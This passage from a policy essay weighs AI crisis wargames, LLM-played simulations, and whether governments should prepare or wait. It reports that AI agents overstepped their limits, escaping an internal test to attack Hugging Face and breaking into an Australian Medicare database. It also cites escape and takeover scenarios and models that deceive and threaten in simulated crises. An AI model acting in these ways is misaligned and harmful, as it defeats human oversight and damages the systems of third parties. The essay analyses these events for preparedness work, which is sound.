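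Using 40 or 50 of RAND's sessions to run two versions of one scenario would give officials better evidence about whether a capability is worth buying. That would leave fewer sessions for new scenarios, so it makes sense to explore a problem through varied scenarios first and then test the most expensive recommendation.

### The charge of cyber-doom

Some critics object to the genre itself. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responded to news that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. He argues that such scenarios repeat a story that has failed in American cyber policy for 30 years. In this story, disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster or once the story has frightened officials enough. Journalists, he says, then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

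Lawson traces the name "day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. He lists many later cyber exercises and dramas, such as Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. RAND's 1996 study used a scenario of devastating Iranian cyberattacks during a Middle East crisis. Lawson observes that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

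Lawson also thinks a "day after" exercise can work like marketing for a company, by telling members of Congress a story the company wants them to hear. He argues that such appeals to fear often backfire and then benefit nobody. He does not reject planning, though, and he welcomes recent efforts by political scientists to make wargames more systematic.

Defenders can reply that a scenario only has to be plausible to reveal gaps, even if it is unlikely to happen. Players in RAND's 1995 cyber exercises noticed how difficult attribution was, which was worth knowing regardless of how well Iranian hackers performed 30 years later.

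The reply works for cheap measures but not for expensive ones. Suppose a $50 million backup system would prevent $10 billion of damage from a particular attack. It is worth buying if the chance of that attack during the system's life is above 0.5%, so officials don't need to settle whether the chance is 5% or 50%. A $5 billion programme that prevented the same damage would be worth buying only if the chance were above 50%. Its supporters would need evidence about probability, which a scenario cannot supply.

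Designers can write a believable scenario about almost any danger, so a government also has to choose among plausible ones. Thirty years of exaggerated predictions are a good reason to distrust a scenario that ends with a demand for a large budget or a particular law. Those predictions are weaker evidence about the danger itself, because for most of that period no company's AI agents had broken into another company. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that the new scenarios are partly realistic, but it does not show that power and water systems are about to fail.

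### Can AI models replace the players?

Many of these problems would shrink if it were easy to find large numbers of players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which language models can write the scenario, play it, decide the results and analyse the outcome. Snow Globe ran a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than one minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small human group.

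Hogan and Brennen also used it to repeat a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk and 14 times when both were. They warn readers not to rely on the exact frequencies. They had also instructed the hawks to pursue their goals even if that required starting a war, so the result partly reflects those instructions.

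Speed is useful only if the models behave like the people they replace. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same Taiwan game as their human experts, and the more capable models were not closer to human behaviour. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The discussions were less convincing than the choices. Simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no detectable difference. This seems to contradict the result from Snow Globe, but Hogan and Brennen gave each leader a goal, whereas Lamparth and colleagues gave a model the personalities of a whole team. Models may be better at pursuing an assigned goal than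 at imitating a certain kind of person.

Newer models still often choose differently from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with groups of students in four crisis scenarios, including disputes over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second round. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

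The comparison was not entirely fair to the models. Students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the published instructions required each model to decide both rounds for every country in a single answer. The study also did not measure how often two groups of students would have agreed, and if human groups often differ, 54% may be reasonably good.

Solopova and colleagues found that all six models justified their choices mainly by appealing to stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about how to defeat an opponent. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by contrast, three models played against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. They deceived and threatened each other, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since Payne's models played rival leaders in a contest that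 one side would win.

Small changes to that setting also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline and a third of them with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. The choice of model also partly determines the result. In an earlier tournament based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate or betray, Payne and a colleague found in 2025 that Google's models were ruthless and OpenAI's highly cooperative. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he argues that simulations like his are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

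Models can also misjudge what people will do. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides limited resources among several contests and tries to commit more than the opponent to enough of them to win. The models' strategies looked sensible but lost to people's because they were less suited to what other players actually did. The study concludes that models are not reliable substitutes for human subjects. A crisis game is much less abstract, but it also depends on anticipating opponents.

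Using AI as a referee raises a similar difficulty. In Epstein's test, a panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight. Most of the changes cancelled out, so an organiser who checked only the overall success rate would have missed them. The panel's recorded disagreement also did not show which rulings were fragile.

Running many games with a model does not solve the problem of small samples. A thousand games with one model give a precise estimate of how that model behaves under those instructions, but not of how a thousand groups of officials would behave. Models are better suited to preparing an exercise. Designers could have them play a draft script many times to find contradictions, missing information or unanticipated responses, then fix the script before senior officials spend two hours on it.

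## Is rehearsing better than reacting after the event?

An imperfect exercise can still be worth holding if the alternative is worse. For most governments, the alternative is to wait until AI does serious harm and then respond. There are good arguments for waiting. The incidents of 2026 show how governments respond when they have prepared little.

### The case for waiting

Rules written early may target the wrong risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says this is why Anthropic, the AI company he runs, did not ask for strict regulation at first. In 2023 and 2024, the company already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it could not tell what form these risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have created paperwork while missing the main dangers.

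Amodei draws on two older ideas. One, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information they need to judge complicated trade-offs. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is also a reason not to wait, because by the time a government has clear evidence, the technology may be hard to change.

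Anthropic settled on transparency and backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could then use this evidence to write narrower rules. Events partly support this reasoning. In Amodei's account, cyberattacks were the first danger to become undeniable, after Anthropic built its model Claude Mythos Preview, and he thinks biological risks may follow. Had lawmakers passed a detailed law on biological weapons in 2023, it would have addressed biological risks before cyberattacks.

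Early rules can also be hard to change. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. The centre wants governments to move faster, but warns that the Act may be premature and may commit institutions to an approach that does not suit how AI develops.

Crises also create political will. Fakti.bg's *AI companies are preparing for a possible catastrophic crisis* relays an Axios report that a real emergency could bring Washington's parties together, as COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis did. South Korea and Taiwan built their testing systems after outbreaks, not after exercises. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that countries may cooperate seriously on AI only after incidents leave leaders no choice.

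In September 2026, a warning was enough to get politicians talking. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and said AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The response was faster and more bipartisan than after any of four earlier episodes. But a treaty takes years to negotiate.

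Waiting also saves money if the danger never occurs, which matters in a field where, as Lawson complains, people have predicted disaster for 30 years.

Amodei no longer thinks waiting is enough. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four risks, and he wants the government to be able to block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. His account is not neutral, because his company has a commercial interest in which rules apply and when. Even in its earlier position, Anthropic wanted early rules that would collect evidence, rather than no action until a disaster.

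### What waiting can cost

Waiting works only if the first serious event leaves time to learn from it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that would kill at least dozens of people or cause at least billions of dollars in damage. A large country can recover from an event near the bottom of that range and pass a law the following year. But the first event could instead be one of the worst outcomes researchers describe, from which the country could not recover.

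Officials might also fail to recognise the event. An opinion article in The Progressive (2026) argues that an AI catastrophe may not be as obvious as an oil spill or a collapsed building. California requires companies to report AI catastrophes within 15 days, but in Robot Insurgency, rogue agents had spread through the world's networks about a week after the first deaths.

A government that reacts after an event may also act in haste and, out of fear, choose whatever measure is simplest to announce. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that leaders under public pressure could adopt badly designed or draconian measures. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which it argues would slow AI research but also stop people from using new computing power to solve other problems.

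The Progressive proposes keeping prepared legislation "on the shelf" until politicians are ready to pass it. British officials did something similar with the pandemic bill that became a starting point for the emergency law of March 2020. A prepared bill can rest on an outdated view of the danger, so somebody has to keep revising it. Even so, lawmakers would find it easier to correct a draft during an emergency than to write one from scratch.

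### How far behind would a law be?

Researchers often measure AI progress by the "time horizon" of the best models, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), this time horizon doubles roughly every four months.

If capability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D* during a delay of *L* months. With a doubling every four months, a law that takes 18 months allows 4.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 23. If lawmakers began work when the best systems could do one-hour tasks, the law would take effect when the best systems could do 23-hour tasks. IFP's slower estimate of a doubling about every seven months gives a factor of about 6.

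| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times |

The three-year row roughly matches the time the AI Act took. A figure such as 512 is only illustrative, because it assumes that an exponential trend continues unchanged for nine doublings. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not confirm even the 23-hour figure in the example.

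Time horizons also cover only some of what matters, because they come mostly from software tasks. A system that can do tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. According to IFP, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August 2026.

A law's wording affects how quickly it becomes outdated. A rule that lists dangerous AI abilities may be obsolete before it takes effect, while a duty to report break-ins within three days would apply just as well to a much more capable system. Because legislation lags behind AI, there is a case for putting general duties in the law and leaving technical details to an agency that can update them.

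It also affects laws that governments start before any crisis, but those laws have a head start. If a crisis comes 18 months from now, a bill begun today could be in force, while a government that waited would only be starting on one. Playbooks also go out of date. With a doubling every four months, AI would score 64 times higher on this measure after two years, so an agency that rehearses only once is much less prepared than it thinks.

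### Preparing the reaction

Smith and colleagues at RAND accept much of the case for waiting, because they expect crises to drive most American policy on AGI. They value rehearsal as preparation for those crises. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) makes a similar case, both to readers who doubt AI's prospects and to those who expect a great deal from it. It argues that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans to events that could come this decade, and that some steps that now seem unnecessary will look obvious in hindsight.

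Rehearsal can speed up the decisions a government makes in a crisis. Suppose a government needs 80 days to respond to an attack by AI agents. It spends 10 days finding out who was responsible, 10 settling which department is in charge, 20 agreeing on a plan and 40 carrying it out. An exercise and a good playbook could settle the middle two steps beforehand and cut the response to 50 days. They would not by themselves shorten the investigation or the time needed to carry out the plan, which depend on trained staff, equipment and legal powers. If an exercise shows that these are missing, the government still has to pay for the staff and equipment and pass the powers into law.

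People proposed such preparations well before the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, a foreign power that steals a powerful model, and users who get past a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first, some employees are alarmed by what their company is doing but don't know whom in government to contact.

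Their ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors based permanently at AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also propose a dedicated emergency unit, clear duties for each agency, plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. These measures would work together, since a trigger is useful only if an auditor or employee can report that a company has crossed it, and a drill would show whether anyone answers the hotline.

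*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) described a plan for companies, developed at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A company would identify threats, triggers and roles in advance, then monitor its models, act when something went wrong and review the incident afterwards. The plan covered models that the public could already use. Monitoring public use would not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were running in an internal test. Wasil and colleagues had come closer to this incident with a scenario in which a company's safety team feared that a new system could hack its way out of a secure research environment.

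### Rules that wait for a trigger

A conditional rule lets a government decide early and take on most of the burden only if the danger appears. IFP proposes one for automated AI research. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" such research. IFP found "pace" too vague and tried to turn it into a rule.

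The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as bringing existing AI to more people or research that makes further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

The rule is attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on it. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing over 99% of the research tasks by 2032. Others doubt that automation will speed up progress much. Someone who thinks the threshold is decades away loses little by accepting a rule that would not apply until then.

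Measurement is the hard part. IFP says careful analysis should set the thresholds, but it has not produced the numbers. Companies hold most of the evidence, and a company close to a threshold would have reason to describe its work as falling below it. A rule that takes effect too late would be little better than waiting. IFP therefore puts transparency and government expertise first among its 23 proposals, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

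IFP chose measures that would target only serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have benefits even if the risk proved small. The measures were also meant not to penalise cautious companies and countries, or create an agency officials could easily misuse. Better cyber defence easily meets these criteria. An official limit on research would be easier to misuse, since a government could apply it more strictly to companies it disliked.

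Before gathering players, officials can check such a proposal by writing a story in which it succeeds. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example. When the group planned a story about a pause agreed between the United States and China, it realised that the two countries could not verify the agreement because much of the technology needed did not exist. It then added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story.

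The same method can test a decision to wait. The writer has to say what happens right after the first serious incident, who drafts the law, what evidence they have and whether the companies agree with it. If the story works only because the incident is small and Congress acts within a month, the policy of waiting depends on those two assumptions. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers can become attached to one future, or more confident in it because they have described it in detail. It recommends outside reviewers and several scenarios with different starting points.

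### How governments reacted in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face shows roughly how long a reaction takes. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August, gives the early dates, and METR published a brief investigation on 26 August. In September, Axios reported a Senate inquiry and an agreement between the United States and China on a channel for AI incidents.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
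|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents begin to attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | METR publishes an independent investigation | 46 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | At most 62 |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI-incident channel with China | 76 |
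| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 80 |
| 3 December | The companies and officials set dates for parts of the accord | 145 |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for the companies' minimum internal standards | 204 |

The attack did not cause everything in the table, because politicians were also reacting to rapid progress in AI and to Coxon's resignation. The table omits the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, because Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

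Companies felt the pressure first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed the letter on pacing by 30 July, and described why no company wanted to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work on safety grounds, but Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported in September that both had resumed it with new safeguards. At that point, the government had a voluntary system that could give it up to 30 days of early access to new models. Such a system is a poor defence against agents that escape while their developer is still testing them.

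The commitments in the accord that followed include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. The White House unveiled an executive order the same day as the accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

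Nine weeks later, the companies agreed to dates for putting the accord into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the planned controls also cover biological security, and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

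Under these deadlines, auditors could start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to be audited against. The companies write those standards themselves, and the announced milestones include no penalty for missing a date.

Supporters of waiting can point to an accord signed in 80 days, much faster than a law that takes three years. The attack may also have helped persuade companies to accept outside auditors, and the agreed controls address what had just gone wrong. But 204 days will have passed before the minimum standards are due. With capability doubling every four months, systems would by then be about three times as capable.

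A second incident had no measurable government response time, because the government might never have known about it. OpenAI's models broke into a database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and tried to get into those of at least three other government agencies. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* reports, second-hand from The Atlantic, that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have found out if the company had not told them. If Kwon is right, the government's ability to react depended on OpenAI being honest about what its own models had done.

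### Which gaps had the exercises already named?

Several of the problems were familiar to people who had read the exercise reports.

| Gap that players identified | Where | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an attack to an AI agent and its owner | Robot Insurgency | OpenAI identified its own agents on the ninth day |
| Independent government knowledge of AI systems | RAND's European and economic exercises | Australia probably learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI admitted it |
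| Expert analysis of a rogue agent within days | Robot Insurgency | METR's independent findings appeared on day 46 |
| A channel to China for incidents with rogue AI | Robot Insurgency | The United States announced one on day 76 |
| Ways for allies to trace and answer attacks together | RAND's games on foreign influence | An American company's models broke into an Australian government database |
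| Shutting down selected machines | Robot Insurgency | Some politicians want a compulsory "kill switch", which experts doubt would work |

The dates matter in this comparison. RAND published its Robot Insurgency report nine months before the attack, so officials could have acted on it. It released the European report only in July 2026, two months after the economic games ended. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) reports that the games on foreign influence ended in April.

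A long list of requests is also likely to match some later events. The players in Robot Insurgency asked for more than a dozen capabilities and plans, and some, such as electromagnetic pulse weapons, had no bearing on the July attack. The real incidents were also far smaller than the fictional one. Still, the matches involve the requests players made most insistently. All four groups wanted better attribution and a channel to China.

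It is harder to show that acting on the reports would have changed the outcome. A government with its own analysts might have understood the July attack within days, but it probably would not have prevented the attack, since the agents escaped inside a company. There is also no evidence that the exercises led to the American channel to China, which the two governments could have wanted for many other reasons.

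Rehearsal also can't replace a political choice. The administration preferred cooperating with companies to regulating them, and it might have signed the same accord even after many exercises. But a prepared government could have asked for more in return. Wasil and colleagues had already described auditors stationed inside AI companies with privileged access to security information. An official who brought that text to the negotiations could have asked why the companies were offering only to hire their own auditors.

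### Companies rehearse the aftermath

AI companies are also preparing for the next crisis, including its politics. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They expect it to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The attack might come from agents that escape an internal test, or from a criminal misusing an already available model.

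Axios described a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies as an example of what one person can do. A hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, including Chinese models, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* relays a report that the companies do not expect new regulation to pass under current conditions and want to influence the laws that American leaders turn to after a disaster.

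Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which reposts the Axios article, describes more of the companies' assumptions. Planners expected Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI, then run into difficulties. Members of Congress might not understand the technology, slowing data centre construction could hurt a fragile economy, and anyone could keep using the models that developers had already released for download. According to Axios, the companies are mainly racing to educate members of Congress.

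Some of this is useful. European ministers encountered the same point about downloadable models in the second turn of their exercise, and it is better for legislators to learn it before a crisis than during one. But the companies are also deciding which difficulties Congress hears about, so Lawson's warning that such stories can work as marketing applies most strongly here.

After an event, the first drafts and briefings to reach lawmakers will come from whoever prepared them, and at present the companies are preparing. This weakens the case for waiting, whose supporters expect lawmakers to study what happened and then write a well-aimed rule. A government that wants a choice of responses needs its own people to work through the same events beforehand, with access to technical advice that the companies don't control.

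Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. They have unusual access to information, but Axios did not name them or describe how it chose them, so officials should not treat their forecast as a probability when budgeting.

### What would a plan have to save?

The choice between rehearsing and waiting depends partly on cost, and an invented example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose a government spends $50 million on exercises, a playbook and the recommended repairs, and the work stays useful for one year before AI changes too much. The chance of a serious AI crisis that year is 2%, and a crisis would cost $100 billion. Good preparation could avoid 10% of that loss, but there is only a 30% chance that the plan fits the crisis that occurs.

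The expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. A tenth of that, $200 million, is avoidable. With a 30% chance that the plan fits, the expected saving is $60 million, so the government comes out $10 million ahead. If it carries out only half of the lessons, and all the lessons are equally valuable, the saving falls to $30 million and the government loses $20 million.

| Assumption changed | Expected saving | Gain or loss after the $50 million cost |
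|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | Gain of $10 million |
| The government carries out half of the lessons | $30 million | Loss of $20 million |
| The chance of a crisis is 1% | $30 million | Loss of $20 million |
| The measures help in any AI crisis | $200 million | Gain of $150 million |
| A crisis would cost ten times as much | $600 million | Gain of $550 million |

In the fourth row, the risk of preparing for the wrong crisis almost disappears, which is why no-regret measures, such as backup communications and an agreed chain of command, deserve to come first. The last row shows that a very large loss can justify preparing rather than waiting, even if the loss is unlikely, but this result is only as reliable as the guess about the loss's size. A dollar figure is not a sensible guide for a loss that nobody could recover from.

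The figures in this example are all invented, and a real estimate of the chance of a crisis would have to come from outside the exercise. The government directly controls one of the numbers, the share of lessons it carries out, and would have to carry out five-sixths of them to break even. After Exercise Cygnus, British officials had completed eight of 22 by June 2020. At that rate, the $50 million plan would save about $22 million.
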